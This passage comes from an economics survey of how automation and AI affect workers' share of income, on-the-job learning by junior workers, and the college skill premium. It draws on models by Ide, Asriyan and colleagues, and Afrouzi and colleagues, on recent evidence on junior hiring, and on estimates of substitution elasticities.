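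From American data up to 2019, Bond and Kremens estimate that A − δ − ρ is at least 4.8 percent. With σ at 0.5, the threshold is therefore at least 2.4 percent a year. They estimate the actual speed of automation, q, at about 0.9 percent and conclude that it is too slow for capital to take everything. One of their calculations uses Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would affect tasks worth about 5 percent of GDP within ten years. That forecast now looks low. If firms automated the 22 percent of tasks in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario within ten years, and kept up the pace, q would be about 2.5 percent, slightly above the lowest possible threshold.

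Even below the threshold, workers' share may end up far smaller than today's 60 percent. For σ between 0.4 and 0.7, Bond and Kremens calculate a lower bound of between 18 and 8.5 percent, though the actual share could be well above this.

In all the long-run outcomes that Bond and Kremens describe, wages and workers' consumption keep growing and people work fewer and fewer hours, even when the wage share of income vanishes. That share vanishes when automation is above the threshold because owners' incomes grow faster than wages. Workers may also buy capital themselves, and if automation is fast enough, nearly all of their spending eventually comes from it. How much they gain then depends on the returns they can earn. Households in the model differ only in how costly it is for them to hold capital, and this is enough to divide them into workers and capitalists. Cheap investment funds could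 therefore help low-skilled workers more than a lower skill premium would.

Bond and Kremens also compare two ways for a government to guarantee workers a given share of national income. It can tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, or it can slow automation until wages provide the same share. Both reduce growth, but slowing automation reduces it more. For a target of 10 percent, with σ at 0.5 and A at its minimum of 11.1 percent, consumption grows more than a third faster under the tax.

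Hidalgo-Pérez reaches the opposite conclusion about the speed of AI progress. In his model, total wages over ten years would be about 8 percent higher if AI advanced at roughly half its present rate, because workers would have more time to renew their skills. His model includes the loss of skills, which Bond and Kremens leave out, but it omits capital accumulation. A tax on capital can replace lost income, but it does not give workers more time to learn.

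## Entry-level automation and the skills of the next generation

People learn many of their job skills at work, often from an older colleague. A junior lawyer who reviews contracts for a partner also learns how the partner negotiates. If software reviews the contracts, the firm saves money now but may be short of good negotiators in twenty years. In models of this problem, skill is a by-product of junior work, so automating that work changes the supply of skilled people a generation later. Most earlier models either fix the number of skilled workers or let people acquire skill through formal education.

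The main wage gap in these models is the experience premium, the pay of experienced workers divided by the pay of juniors. Both groups may have degrees, so the experience premium can rise while the gap between graduates and non-graduates stays the same or falls.

### Learning from the best experts

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people cannot write down and can pass on only by working together. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert with skill q runs a project made up of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks, and novices do the rest. The project produces

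q·m^I·h^(N−I)

where m is the productivity of machines and h is the lower productivity of novices. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with the same skill as that expert.

Each project needs n = N − I novices, where n > 1. Since there are as many novices as experts, only a share 1/n of the experts can find enough staff. The least skilled experts drop out, and each of the others trains n successors. Average skill therefore rises from one generation to the next, even without new inventions. This growth lasts only if a few experts are far better than the rest. When the share of experts with skill above q falls in proportion to q^(−1/θ), output grows in the long run by a factor of n^θ per period.

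In one of Ide's illustrations, n is 1.7, θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and the discount factor corresponds to ten-year periods. Output then grows by 30 percent per period, or 2.7 percent a year. If machines take over slightly more of each project, n falls to 1.5. By the model's equations, output before machine costs immediately rises by 22 percent, because each project produces more and the freed novices allow more experts to run projects. But growth slows to 2.0 percent a year, and after about forty years output is lower than it would have been without the new machines.

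In this example, the share of experts who run projects rises from 59 to 67 percent, and the additional experts are less skilled than any who were already teaching. Some novices now learn from these experts instead of better ones, and later teach less to their own novices. Every novice still has a job, so statistics on the number of entry-level jobs would not show this change.

Evidence from before generative AI suggests that first jobs matter in this way. Ide cites research by Paul Oyer, who found that economists entering a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that Spanish workers whose first employer was large had persistently higher earnings, partly because they seem to have learned more there. Both studies support the assumption that moving young workers between employers has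 lasting effects, though neither is about automation.

### Why the market automates too much

Novices accept lower wages to work with better experts because they will earn more later. They would even pay to work with the very best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender could neither verify tacit knowledge nor seize it if the borrower defaulted. Wages therefore cannot fall below zero, and more novices want to work with the best experts than there are places. With the values above, about 27 percent of novices work for no wage.

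When a leading expert replaces part of a novice's work with a machine, the expert gains the extra output. The novice who loses the position also loses future income, but cannot pay the expert to keep it. The expert therefore ignores that loss, and the economy automates too much. Ide shows that adoption lowers welfare, measured as the discounted sum of everyone's income, if people give enough weight to the future. In the example, ignoring the cost of machines, this happens if they discount future income by less than about 5 percent a year.

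The wage floor of zero is hard to take literally, because leading law firms and banks pay their new recruits well. Ide points out, though, that these recruits work very long hours and that many applicants compete for each place. The argument also holds with a higher floor. If living costs or convention prevent firms from cutting starting salaries, applicants still cannot bid for the best places by accepting lower pay.

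Automation can also increase the number of people who learn from the most skilled experts. If machines need less supervision than novices, experts can run more projects at once and may train more novices in total. This happens only if machines are much more productive than novices and the remaining human tasks do not take up most of the expert's time. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also raises growth. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing, such as formatting documents, does not harm their learning.

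In the example, automation raises average expert income from 2.2 to 2.4 times the average novice wage. The expert average includes those who earn nothing because they cannot run a project. Among experts who run one, the ratio falls from 3.7 to 3.6 because less skilled experts now run projects too. The model has no workers outside the professions, so it has no graduate premium. If the productivity of other workers kept growing at the old rate, slower growth in expertise would eventually lower the graduate premium, even if the pay gap between experienced and junior professionals widened.

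### Can learning break down altogether?

In the latest version of the model, automation slows growth but does not end it, as long as each expert still trains more than one novice. The outcome can be worse in a 2025 version. There, novices learn from several randomly chosen experts and can add their own ideas, and experts give novices more work when machines are expensive.

If machines are expensive enough, novices do all the routine work and knowledge grows as fast as it can. At intermediate prices, machines do part of the work and growth is slower. If machines are very cheap, novices get too little experience to replace the knowledge that retiring experts take with them. Novices also have less to gain from each generation of experts, so they demand higher wages, which encourages further automation. Knowledge shrinks until output reaches a minimum. The same decline occurs at intermediate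 prices if the economy starts with too little knowledge.

In one example, knowledge grows by 9.5 percent per generation when a machine costs 1.2 units of output, grows by 2.5 percent when the cost is 1.05, and shrinks by 13 percent or more when the cost is 0.75. The experience premium may then fall, because experts have less skill to sell and novices are no longer willing to work for nothing.

The 2025 version also estimates how much annual growth the United States could lose:

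loss = 100·(1 + g)·[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before AI, which Ide sets at 2 percent a year, and T is the length of a generation, set at 20 years. The tail parameter θ is 0.5. The share of growth that comes from spreading existing knowledge, x, is 65 percent, and a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Basis for the figure | Growth lost per year |
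|---|---|---|
| 5% | Acemoglu's 2024 estimate for AI | 0.05 points |
| 15% | World Economic Forum survey of employers | 0.17 points |
| 30% | Estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 0.35 points |

Aghion and Bunel expect AI to raise productivity by about 7 percent over ten years. With 30 percent of entry-level tasks automated, the formula implies that the small annual losses from slower learning would cancel this gain twenty years after adoption. After sixty years, output would be 13 percent lower than without AI.

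The value of x is the weakest input. Two earlier studies attribute between 25 and 40 percent of productivity growth to knowledge from abroad. Ide takes the midpoint and doubles it, assuming that knowledge spreading within a country matters just as much. The formula also assumes that all this knowledge passes from experts to novices, and none between colleagues of the same age. With other values of x and θ, the loss ranges from 0.006 to 0.54 points.

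Ide described the exercise as neither a calibration nor a forecast, and the main text of the 2026 version no longer includes it. If AI took over 22 percent of entry-level tasks, the share of all tasks it takes over in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, annual growth would be about 0.25 percentage points lower. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives to research, which could easily raise growth by more than that.

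### Careers that pay later

Junior automation can reduce skills even if every worker who wants a junior job can get one and can borrow freely. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, people choose between two sectors. The traditional sector pays the same wage at any age. In the modern sector, people must work as juniors when young to qualify for senior jobs later. Modern output is

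S^α·(J + k)^(1−α)

where S is senior work, J is junior work by people, and k is junior work by machines. The exponent α is above 1/2, which ensures that seniors earn more than juniors. Machines are perfect substitutes for juniors, so once firms use them, the junior wage equals the cost of automating a junior's work, χ. The wages in the long run are

w_J = χ and w_S = α·[(1 − α)/χ]^((1−α)/α)

A fall in χ lowers the junior wage and raises the senior wage, because each senior now works with more junior input. When machines are only slightly cheaper than juniors, a worker earns the same total over a career but receives more of it later.

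The next table shows how this affects a worker who is initially indifferent between the sectors. In it, α is 2/3 and the interest rate is fixed so that savings double between youth and old age. The traditional sector would pay this worker 100 in each period, which is worth 150 at the start of the career.

| Cost saving from automation | Junior pay | Senior pay | Career total | Value at the start of the career | Experience premium |
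|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 150 | 225 | 150 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 158 | 226 | 147 | 2.34 |
| 20% | 60 | 168 | 228 | 144 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 212 | 250 | 144 | 5.66 |

With a cost saving of 10 percent, the modern career is worth only 147 at the start, so this worker and anyone up to 2.3 percent more productive in modern work choose the traditional sector. Each of them now produces 200 over a lifetime instead of about 225. Those who stay in the modern sector produce only 0.3 percent more than before. Asriyan and colleagues prove that long-run output always falls when the cost saving is small enough. Large savings always raise output, because the gains of those who stay outweigh the loss of experienced workers.

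In earlier examples of immiserization the cause was low saving, whereas here it is the loss of experience. When firms first adopt the machines, the economy still has all the seniors who trained under the old conditions, and they produce more with cheaper junior work. The young people who avoid modern careers also earn more in their first period than they would have as juniors. Output therefore rises for a generation before it falls below its original level.

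Automating senior work has the opposite effect from automating entry-level work. It raises junior pay relative to senior pay, which draws people into careers that build experience. If AI replaced expert judgment as easily as it replaces routine drafting, it could make these careers more attractive to young people.

### What robots may already have done

Asriyan and colleagues fit a version of the model to the United States in 1980, when experienced workers earned 89 percent more than juniors. They treat people outside the labour force as the traditional sector. By their measure, robots could later do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones.

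In the model, robots with a cost saving of 30 percent raise total output, including work at home, by 2.6 percent. They would raise it by 3.5 percent if workers chose the career with the highest total pay. Market output rises by only about half a percent, because the share of people outside the labour force grows by 4.5 percentage points. The actual share among men aged 20 to 59 rose by a similar amount, from 10.4 percent in 1980 to 15.0 percent in 2019, but many other causes, such as poor health, could have contributed. The model's equations imply that the experience premium rises from 1.89 to about 2.17.

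They also compare American industries between 1970 and 2020, using the ages and occupations of each industry's workers in 1980. Among industries equally exposed to robots overall, employment fell about 10 percent more in those where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among young workers. Their workforces also aged, and individual workers' pay rose faster from one year to the next.

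This evidence is stronger for the predicted shift of pay to later life than for the predicted choice of careers. Employment would also fall if firms replaced juniors with robots, even if no one found the career less attractive. A more direct test would be whether these industries later had too few experienced workers and whether senior pay rose as a result.

If the modern sector stands for graduate careers, a 10 percent cost saving lowers the pay of young graduates by 10 percent relative to non-graduates and raises that of older graduates by about 5 percent. Averaged over all ages, the graduate premium hardly changes, though it may rise slightly because the least productive graduates leave for other work. The change measured in a study would therefore depend on the ages covered, with the premium falling among recent graduates and rising among people in their fifties.

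### Why only one of these models has a market failure

Asriyan and colleagues show that although long-run output falls in their model, the market outcome is efficient, meaning that no policy could help one person without hurting another. Juniors earn exactly what their work is worth, and the experience they gain belongs to them. They can borrow against their future pay, so they compare careers using the same interest rate as everyone else. People who choose the traditional sector accept a lower total income to get more of it early, and they take the full cost of that choice into account.

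In Ide's model, novices cannot pay for a place with a better expert once the wage has reached the floor. The expert therefore does not consider the future value of that place when deciding whether to automate. If novices could borrow and pay, experts would choose them over machines wherever the learning was worth more than the machine's extra output.

The two models therefore imply different policies. Ide suggests taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation, subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors, and public support for apprenticeships. These measures can raise total welfare because they correct a market failure. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, a tax on junior automation could restore long-run output, but it would take the higher senior wage away from people who trained before the machines arrived. A government might still choose the tax to help later generations,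 but it would be redistributing income.

The transfers that Sachs and Kotlikoff suggest involve the same choice. They leave every generation better off than before machines improved, but people who are old when the improvement happens would gain more without the transfers.

Better student loans would not clearly solve either problem. Asriyan and colleagues find that limits on borrowing may make the fall in output larger or smaller. The limits make it harder to live on junior pay, but they also lower the interest rate by reducing demand for loans. In the other model, ordinary loans would help only if novices could use them to pay experts for training, an arrangement few employers would openly accept.

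### When everyone's learning depends on everyone's tasks

The amount people learn may also depend on decisions across a whole industry. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, rank tasks by how hard they are to automate. Technology does the tasks up to a point τ*, and workers do the rest, up to a frontier f. Each worker's skill grows at the rate

φ = δ·(f − τ*)

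where δ measures how much people learn from a given range of tasks. People start as workers and choose when to become managers. Managers use their skill, together with the same technology, to keep up the frontier by developing new products and tasks. Cheaper technology can therefore reduce learning by automating existing tasks or increase it by helping managers create new ones.

With the same technology and preferences, the economy can settle into either of two outcomes. In one, workers learn quickly, so they put off becoming managers, which makes skilled workers plentiful and cheap. Firms then have less reason to automate, and many tasks remain for workers to learn from. In the other, workers learn slowly and become managers almost immediately. Workers are then scarce and expensive, so firms automate most tasks, leaving few for workers to learn from.

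The table shows an example calculated from a simplified version of the model with illustrative parameter values. The price of technology is the same in both columns.

| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 88% | 97% |
| Skill on becoming a manager (beginner = 1) | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| Beginner's wage | 100 | 126 |
| Manager's pay divided by beginner's wage | 6.6 | 1.3 |
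| Beginner's expected lifetime income | 100 | 50 |

Beginners earn more in the low-learning outcome than in the better one, but their expected lifetime earnings are only half as large. The experience premium is five times as large in the better outcome, because managers have learned more and because workers need a strong reason to stop learning. A narrow gap between junior and senior pay can therefore be a sign that people have stopped acquiring skills. The graduate premium would not show this, since everyone in this model starts with the same education.

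Firms earn nearly the same profits in both outcomes, so they have little reason to move the economy from one to the other. Skills are useful throughout an industry, and no single firm or worker has a noticeable effect on how much people learn. A worker who offers to accept lower pay for more varied work cannot change this, even without a wage floor. In Ide's model, by contrast, a payment from one novice to one expert would be enough to correct the market failure.

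Afrouzi and colleagues propose a tax on profits from automated tasks and a subsidy at the same rate for creating new tasks. The rate depends on how much learning is worth to the rest of the economy. If firms should behave as though workers cost 5 percent less than their true value, the model's baseline parameters give a rate of about 14 percent. A general tax on AI would work less well, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks.

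In the April 2026 paper, cheaper technology increases learning in the high-learning outcome and reduces it in the low-learning one. In slides from the summer of 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues revise the model by limiting how far the frontier can expand and letting managers go on learning. The economy now follows a single path from any starting point, and the skills it already has determine where that path leads. While technology is still expensive, a fall in its price creates more tasks and increases learning, but once technology becomes very cheap, automation takes over and learning at work collapses.

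At very low prices, even a planner who took every effect into account would let machines do all the work that workers learn from. Leaving this choice to the market causes a significant loss only at intermediate prices, when the right policy could keep the economy on a path with more learning. The slides show that, in a simpler case with a fixed frontier, the outcome where cheaper technology increases learning is unstable, so a small loss of skill would move the economy towards the low-learning outcome. The optimistic result of the April paper is therefore less secure than it first appeared.

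### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

All these models concern changes over a generation, but an early sign would be fewer juniors in jobs that AI can do. Ide summarises the studies so far, including one by Berger and colleagues (2024) that treats the sudden release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. It finds that weekly advertisements for entry-level white-collar jobs fell by 18 percent in occupations more exposed to generative AI.

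*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), uses payroll records to compare employment across age groups and occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) find that junior employment fell by 9 percent at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not. They call AI "seniority-biased" because it replaces junior work and complements the judgment of senior staff.

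Other events could explain part of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended a hiring boom at about the same time. Employers in a downturn often stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced staff, so juniors would suffer first even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all employees equally, but the comparison cannot fully remove a shock that mainly affects young programmers. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms, for instance because they were already planning to reorganise.

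Some studies find gains for young workers. Johnston and Makridis (2025) find that employment and wages rose for younger workers after AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the study's data may be too coarse to show the losses. In Brazil, Gustavo de Souza (2025) finds that AI replaced low-wage office workers but helped younger and less experienced workers in production. Among these studies, the American payroll data give the most convincing evidence on exposed white-collar jobs because they separate workers by both age and occupation. The decline they show is relative, so it does not mean that the same percentage of young people are out of work.

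A fall in junior hiring is also only indirect evidence that people are learning less. Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and in the model this kind of move slows learning. But no study has yet followed displaced juniors to their next employers and measured how much they learn there. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Afrouzi and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Participants randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer of the skills they would need later in their careers. This suggests that juniors who keep their jobs may also learn less, which employment figures do not measure. The first people to start work after ChatGPT's release have only about four years of experience, so any shortage of experts would not appear in wages until much later.

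## What data say about the premium and the elasticities

Data on AI cover only a few years, but records of American pay by education go back more than a century. Goldin and Katz find in *The Race Between Education and Technology* that pay gaps were exceptionally large around 1900 and then narrowed in several stages over eight decades. The gaps widened again from the early 1980s, and by 2005 the college premium was back at its 1915 level.

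The rise has since slowed. *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, puts the log wage gap between workers with and without a degree at 0.299 in 1979, 0.488 in 2000 and 0.519 in 2015. The gap grew by 0.9 log points a year before 2000 and by 0.2 afterwards. Higher returns to education also explain less of the rise in American wage inequality than they used to. Katz, in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, attributes 75 percent of the rise between 1980 and 2000 to them, but only 33 percent of the rise between 2000 and 2023.

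The current size of the premium depends on the measure. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate a log premium of 0.575 for 2026, which means that graduates earn 78 percent more than other workers, down from 87 percent in 2022. College Board figures in The College Investor show that median earnings in 2024 for full-time workers aged 25 and over were $81,800 with a bachelor's degree and $50,600 with only a high-school diploma, a gap of 62 percent. Brookings' *What college affordability debates get wrong on the returns to college* compares median earnings between the ages of 18 and 65 and finds that graduates earn two to three times as much, and that the ratio is higher now than in 2000.

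### The premium over a working life

Annual figures compare people of different ages in the same year. Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, also follow American men who started work in the same decade. The table shows the weekly wage of men with at least some college education divided by that of men with none. "Young" means less than ten years of work experience, and "old" means 30 to 39 years.

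| Start of career | Premium when young | Premium among old workers in that year | The same cohort's premium when old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| 1950 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| 1960 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| 1970 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 1980 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 1990 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.90 |

In 1980, a young man could see that older men with a college education earned 45 percent more than older men without one. When his cohort reached that age in 2010, the gap was 75 percent. The 1980 figure could not reflect changes in technology and schooling over the next thirty years.

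Kong, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2018), in *Explaining Cross-Cohort Differences in Life-Cycle Earnings*, find an even larger divergence. Among people who started work in 1940, earnings grew 4-fold between ages 25 and 55 for the college-educated and 3.6-fold for others. For those who started in 1980, the figures were 2.6 and 1.5. The relative earnings of the college-educated therefore rose by 11 percent in the first group and by 73 percent in the second.

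In overlapping-generations models, students decide whether to attend college based on the skill premium they expect over their lifetimes. A fall in the premium over a few years may be weak evidence of what a degree will be worth to people who are now 20.

### Schooling, training and technology since 1940

Fonseca and colleagues explain these patterns with an overlapping-generations model in which each period lasts ten years. People go to college if the expected gain in lifetime wages exceeds their personal cost of studying. At work, they divide their time between producing and training. Someone with skill h who trains for a share e of the time has the following skill ten years later:

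0.9·h + a·(e·h)^0.75

Here a is the person's ability to learn. The worker supplies (1 − e)·h units of efficient labour, and the wage is this amount multiplied by the market price of a unit. Output is

Y = X·[Eᵤ^η + d·Eₛ^η]^(1/η)

where Eᵤ and Eₛ are the total efficient labour of non-college and college workers. A rise in X makes both groups more productive, while a rise in d favours college workers. Starting skills and learning ability can differ from one cohort to the next. Fonseca and colleagues estimate all of these from census wages and college attendance.

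In the estimates, X rises until 1970 and then falls, and d more than doubles between 1940 and 2020, growing fastest after 1980. Initial skills decline for cohorts that began work after 1960. Learning ability also declines, but more slowly among college workers.

The premium equals the relative price of college labour multiplied by the amount of efficient labour each college worker supplies relative to a non-college worker. The relative price hardly changed over the eighty years. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.06, a doubling of d leaves this price constant if the relative supply of efficient college labour grows about 4.2-fold, and supply grew roughly that much. By this account, education roughly kept pace with technology, and the premium rose because non-college workers fell behind in the skill they brought to work and acquired there.

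To separate the causes, Fonseca and colleagues hold one at a time at its 1970 value.

| Held at its 1970 value | Premium in 1970 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Technology that favours college workers (d) | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.97 |
| Technology that affects everyone (X) | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Starting skills and learning ability | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Share of each cohort that goes to college | 1.48 | 1.82 | 3.03 |

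The premium barely changed between 1970 and 1990 because many more people went to college. Without that expansion, it would have reached 1.82 by 1990. From 1990 to 2020 it rose by 0.42. It would have risen by only 0.07 if later cohorts had kept the skills and learning ability of the 1970 cohort, and by 0.29 if X had not fallen. With d held constant, it would still have risen by 0.42. The effects interact, so they do not add up to the total. The experiments start in 1970, so they do not measure how much each factor contributed to the premium's fall in the 1940s or the recovery that followed.

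The result for d is surprising, because technology that favours graduates is the standard explanation for the premium. Such technology also raises non-college workers' wages, as in the standard race model, and here that gives them more reason to train. With d held constant, non-college men who started work in 1990 would have ended their careers earning 29 percent less than at the start, instead of 58 percent more. College men would have lost almost as much, so the gap would have changed little. The paper's appendix nevertheless calls skill-biased technology the primary factor behind the premium, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

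### What this leaves for automation

The model has no capital, so it does not separately estimate automation's contribution to the premium. Robots and software could affect each of the causes it does estimate. Machines that replace low-skilled workers would raise d. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the fall in X reflects the decline in labour's share of income, which most models with automation capital also predict. If automation caused all of the fall in X, it would account for nearly a third of the rise in the premium after 1990. Machines that take over the tasks from which young workers learn would appear in the model as a lower ability to learn.

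The supposed decline in workers' skills also has a simpler explanation, which is that the mix of people in each education group changed. The share of each cohort with some college education rose from 26 percent in 1940 to 65 percent in 2020. If the additional students were the most able of those who would previously have stayed out, but less able than the typical student, average skill would fall in both groups even if nobody was less skilled than before. Fonseca and colleagues assume that everyone in a cohort has the same starting skills within each education group, so their model cannot capture this effect. They cite falling SAT scores as support, but average scores also depend on who takes the test.

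The evidence is therefore consistent with a larger role for automation than it first appears to be. It does show that schooling strongly restrains the premium. Robot models with fixed groups of workers leave this mechanism out.

### Equipment and graduates

Krusell and colleagues put capital at the centre of their explanation. In their production function, equipment E and graduates form a bundle, which firms combine with non-graduates and with buildings, here K:

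Y = K^α·[c·Lᵤ^γ + (1 − c)·(b·E^ρ + (1 − b)·Lₛ^ρ)^(γ/ρ)]^((1−α)/γ)

Equipment raises the skill premium if γ > ρ, that is, if the bundle replaces non-graduates more easily than equipment replaces graduates. Krusell and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.67 between the bundle and non-graduates, and 0.67 between equipment and graduates, using American data for 1963 to 1992.

The parameters are chosen to fit the model to three features of the data: labour's share of income, the total pay of graduates relative to that of non-graduates, and equal expected returns on equipment and buildings. Firms may hire more people when productivity rises, so actual hours are first replaced with the hours that past conditions would predict. The premium is not a direct target, but it equals relative total pay, which is a target, divided by relative hours, so the model's close fit to the premium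 is a weaker test than it seems. The model also assumes that graduates' relative productivity has no trend of its own, so it can attribute any lasting growth in demand for them only to equipment.

Ohanian and colleagues repeat the exercise with data up to 2019 and obtain elasticities of 1.76 and 0.76. They suggest that equipment may complement graduates slightly less than before because technologies such as AI now replace some skilled jobs. In the 2023 version of their paper, complementarity is much stronger when they count only information and communications technology.

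If the elasticity of substitution between equipment and graduates is below 1 and the number of graduates stays fixed, the bundle of the two cannot grow beyond a certain size, however much equipment firms buy. Equipment can therefore raise the premium only up to a ceiling, whereas robots that replace low-skilled workers can raise it without limit if saving keeps up.

The model fits labour's share of income less well. With parameters estimated on data up to 1992, it predicts that the share would rise from an average of 69 percent to about 78 percent by 2019, but the actual share fell. Re-estimation reduces the error but does not remove it. Capital that replaces workers could explain the gap between the predicted and actual shares. However, Ohanian and colleagues find no clear downward trend in labour's share once they subtract depreciation from income, and the model fits that measure well.

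Studies also disagree about whether the mechanism explains the years since 2000. *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality Twenty Years After* (Maliar, Maliar and Tsener, 2020) fits the model to data up to 2017 and projects that the premium will keep growing. In *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, Baksy (2024) objects that equipment kept getting cheaper after 2000 while growth in the premium slowed. He argues that graduates' high wages led firms to adopt technology that needs fewer graduates, much as high wages for low-skilled workers lead to automation in Hémous and Olsen's model.

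Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. The premium that Ohanian and colleagues use rose by about a quarter between 1992 and 2019, while the Economic Policy Institute's figures imply a rise of only 8 percent up to 2015.

French data suggest a smaller effect. *Capital-Skill Complementarity in Firms and in the Aggregate Economy* estimates substitution inside individual firms and allows graduates' productivity to follow any trend. In an earlier version of the paper, cheaper equipment raises the French skill premium by about 6 percent, but other changes offset most of that increase.

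The skill group that capital complements more can also change over time. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada use immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate how capital affected manufacturing workers. Until about 1890, capital complemented low-skilled workers more than high-skilled ones. An elasticity estimated from the computer age may therefore poorly predict the effects of the next technology.

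### How easily graduates and non-graduates replace each other

Economists have measured the elasticity between graduates and non-graduates more often than the others, yet they still disagree about its value. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, collected 729 estimates from 76 studies, with a mean of 1.9. After correcting for two biases, they put the US elasticity between 0.6 and 0.9. In the published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), they instead reported a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2.

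The published version works with the inverse of the elasticity, which measures how much the premium falls when the supply of graduates rises. Journals tend to publish studies that find a clear effect, which exaggerates the average response. Correcting for this bias implies that supply affects the premium less and that graduates and other workers replace each other more easily. Estimates of the elasticity are lower for poorer countries. Behar (2023), in *The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor in developing countries*, finds values at or just above 2 in a global panel, and 1.7 to 1.8 when he allows for dynamics in Latin American data.

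These differences are large enough to reverse the predicted effect of AI. The next table shows how the skill premium changes under each estimate when robots increase the amount of low-skill work by 10 percent, or when AI does the same for high-skill work. The calculations use the production function of Bloom and colleagues, with their exponents of 3/4 for robots and 1/2 for AI.

| Source | Elasticity | Effect of robots | Effect of AI |
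|---|---|---|---|
| Havranek and colleagues, 2020 | 0.6 to 0.9 | +14.5% to +8.6% | −10.5% to −5.7% |
| Autor and colleagues | 1.62 | +3.6% | −1.1% |
| Ohanian and colleagues | 1.76 | +3.1% | −0.7% |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2.06 | +2.3% | +0.1% |
| Havranek and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 0 | +2.4% |

With an elasticity of 4, robots no longer affect the skill premium, and AI raises it because AI's exponent, φ, is then below γ.

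The table is a rough guide because these studies measure substitution between workers, while γ describes substitution between kinds of work that machines also do. If robots already do much low-skill work, a measured elasticity between workers overstates the elasticity used in the model. An elasticity near 2 is probably the safest reading of the evidence, and at that value the sign of AI's effect depends almost entirely on φ.

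### The missing estimates for robots and AI

Nobody has a reliable estimate of φ. Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for it and cite a study of robot data for their robot exponent. They call for precise estimates of both parameters.

Ordinary elasticity estimates for capital and labour cannot be used for AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that they combine too many types of capital to be informative about it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing countries, likewise notes that existing estimates concern traditional capital. The closest substitute is perhaps Luduvice and Pinheiro's fitted model, in which AI complements graduates.

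A direct estimate would require data on how much firms use AI in graduate and non-graduate jobs, and on how that use changes with the price of AI relative to wages. Economists also lack estimates of how easily AI can replace non-graduates and how easily robots can replace graduates. The model of Bloom and colleagues rules out both kinds of replacement.

Studies of robots at least indicate the direction of their effect on the skill premium. Bloom and colleagues cite American and German research in which robots lowered the wages of low-skilled workers much more than those of high-skilled workers. *Does Robot Equipment Capital Affect Skill-Wage Inequality?* (2026) combines data on household incomes in China with data on robot capital in each region, and finds that robots widened the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

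The Chinese study attributes this partly to higher productivity among skilled workers, which is closer to capital–skill complementarity than to the replacement of low-skilled workers. Regional comparisons are also limited because richer regions may attract both robots and well-paid graduates, and because effects that spread across the whole country, such as cheaper goods, do not show up in differences between regions. This evidence therefore supports the claim that robots raise the premium, but does not provide the elasticity needed to calculate by how much.

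### Has AI already changed relative pay?

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024) suggest in a policy brief that AI may help explain why the premium rose more slowly in the 2000s and 2010s. This is doubtful because the slowdown began more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

AI is a more plausible cause of the fall in the premium since 2022. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find that wage growth slowed most in occupations with high exposure to generative AI, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. They attribute about 28 percent of the fall (1.4 of the 5.1 log points) to this exposure. Their supply-and-demand calculation implies the first sustained drop in relative demand for graduates in a series that starts in 1914.

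Most of the fall therefore has other causes, and even the part linked to AI is uncertain. Exposed occupations include many technology jobs, so the other possible explanations for the decline in junior hiring apply here too. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation that does not involve AI. New technologies require skilled workers at first, but other workers can use them as the technologies age. The pace of invention increased in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In their model, this raises the college premium by 32 percent, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s.

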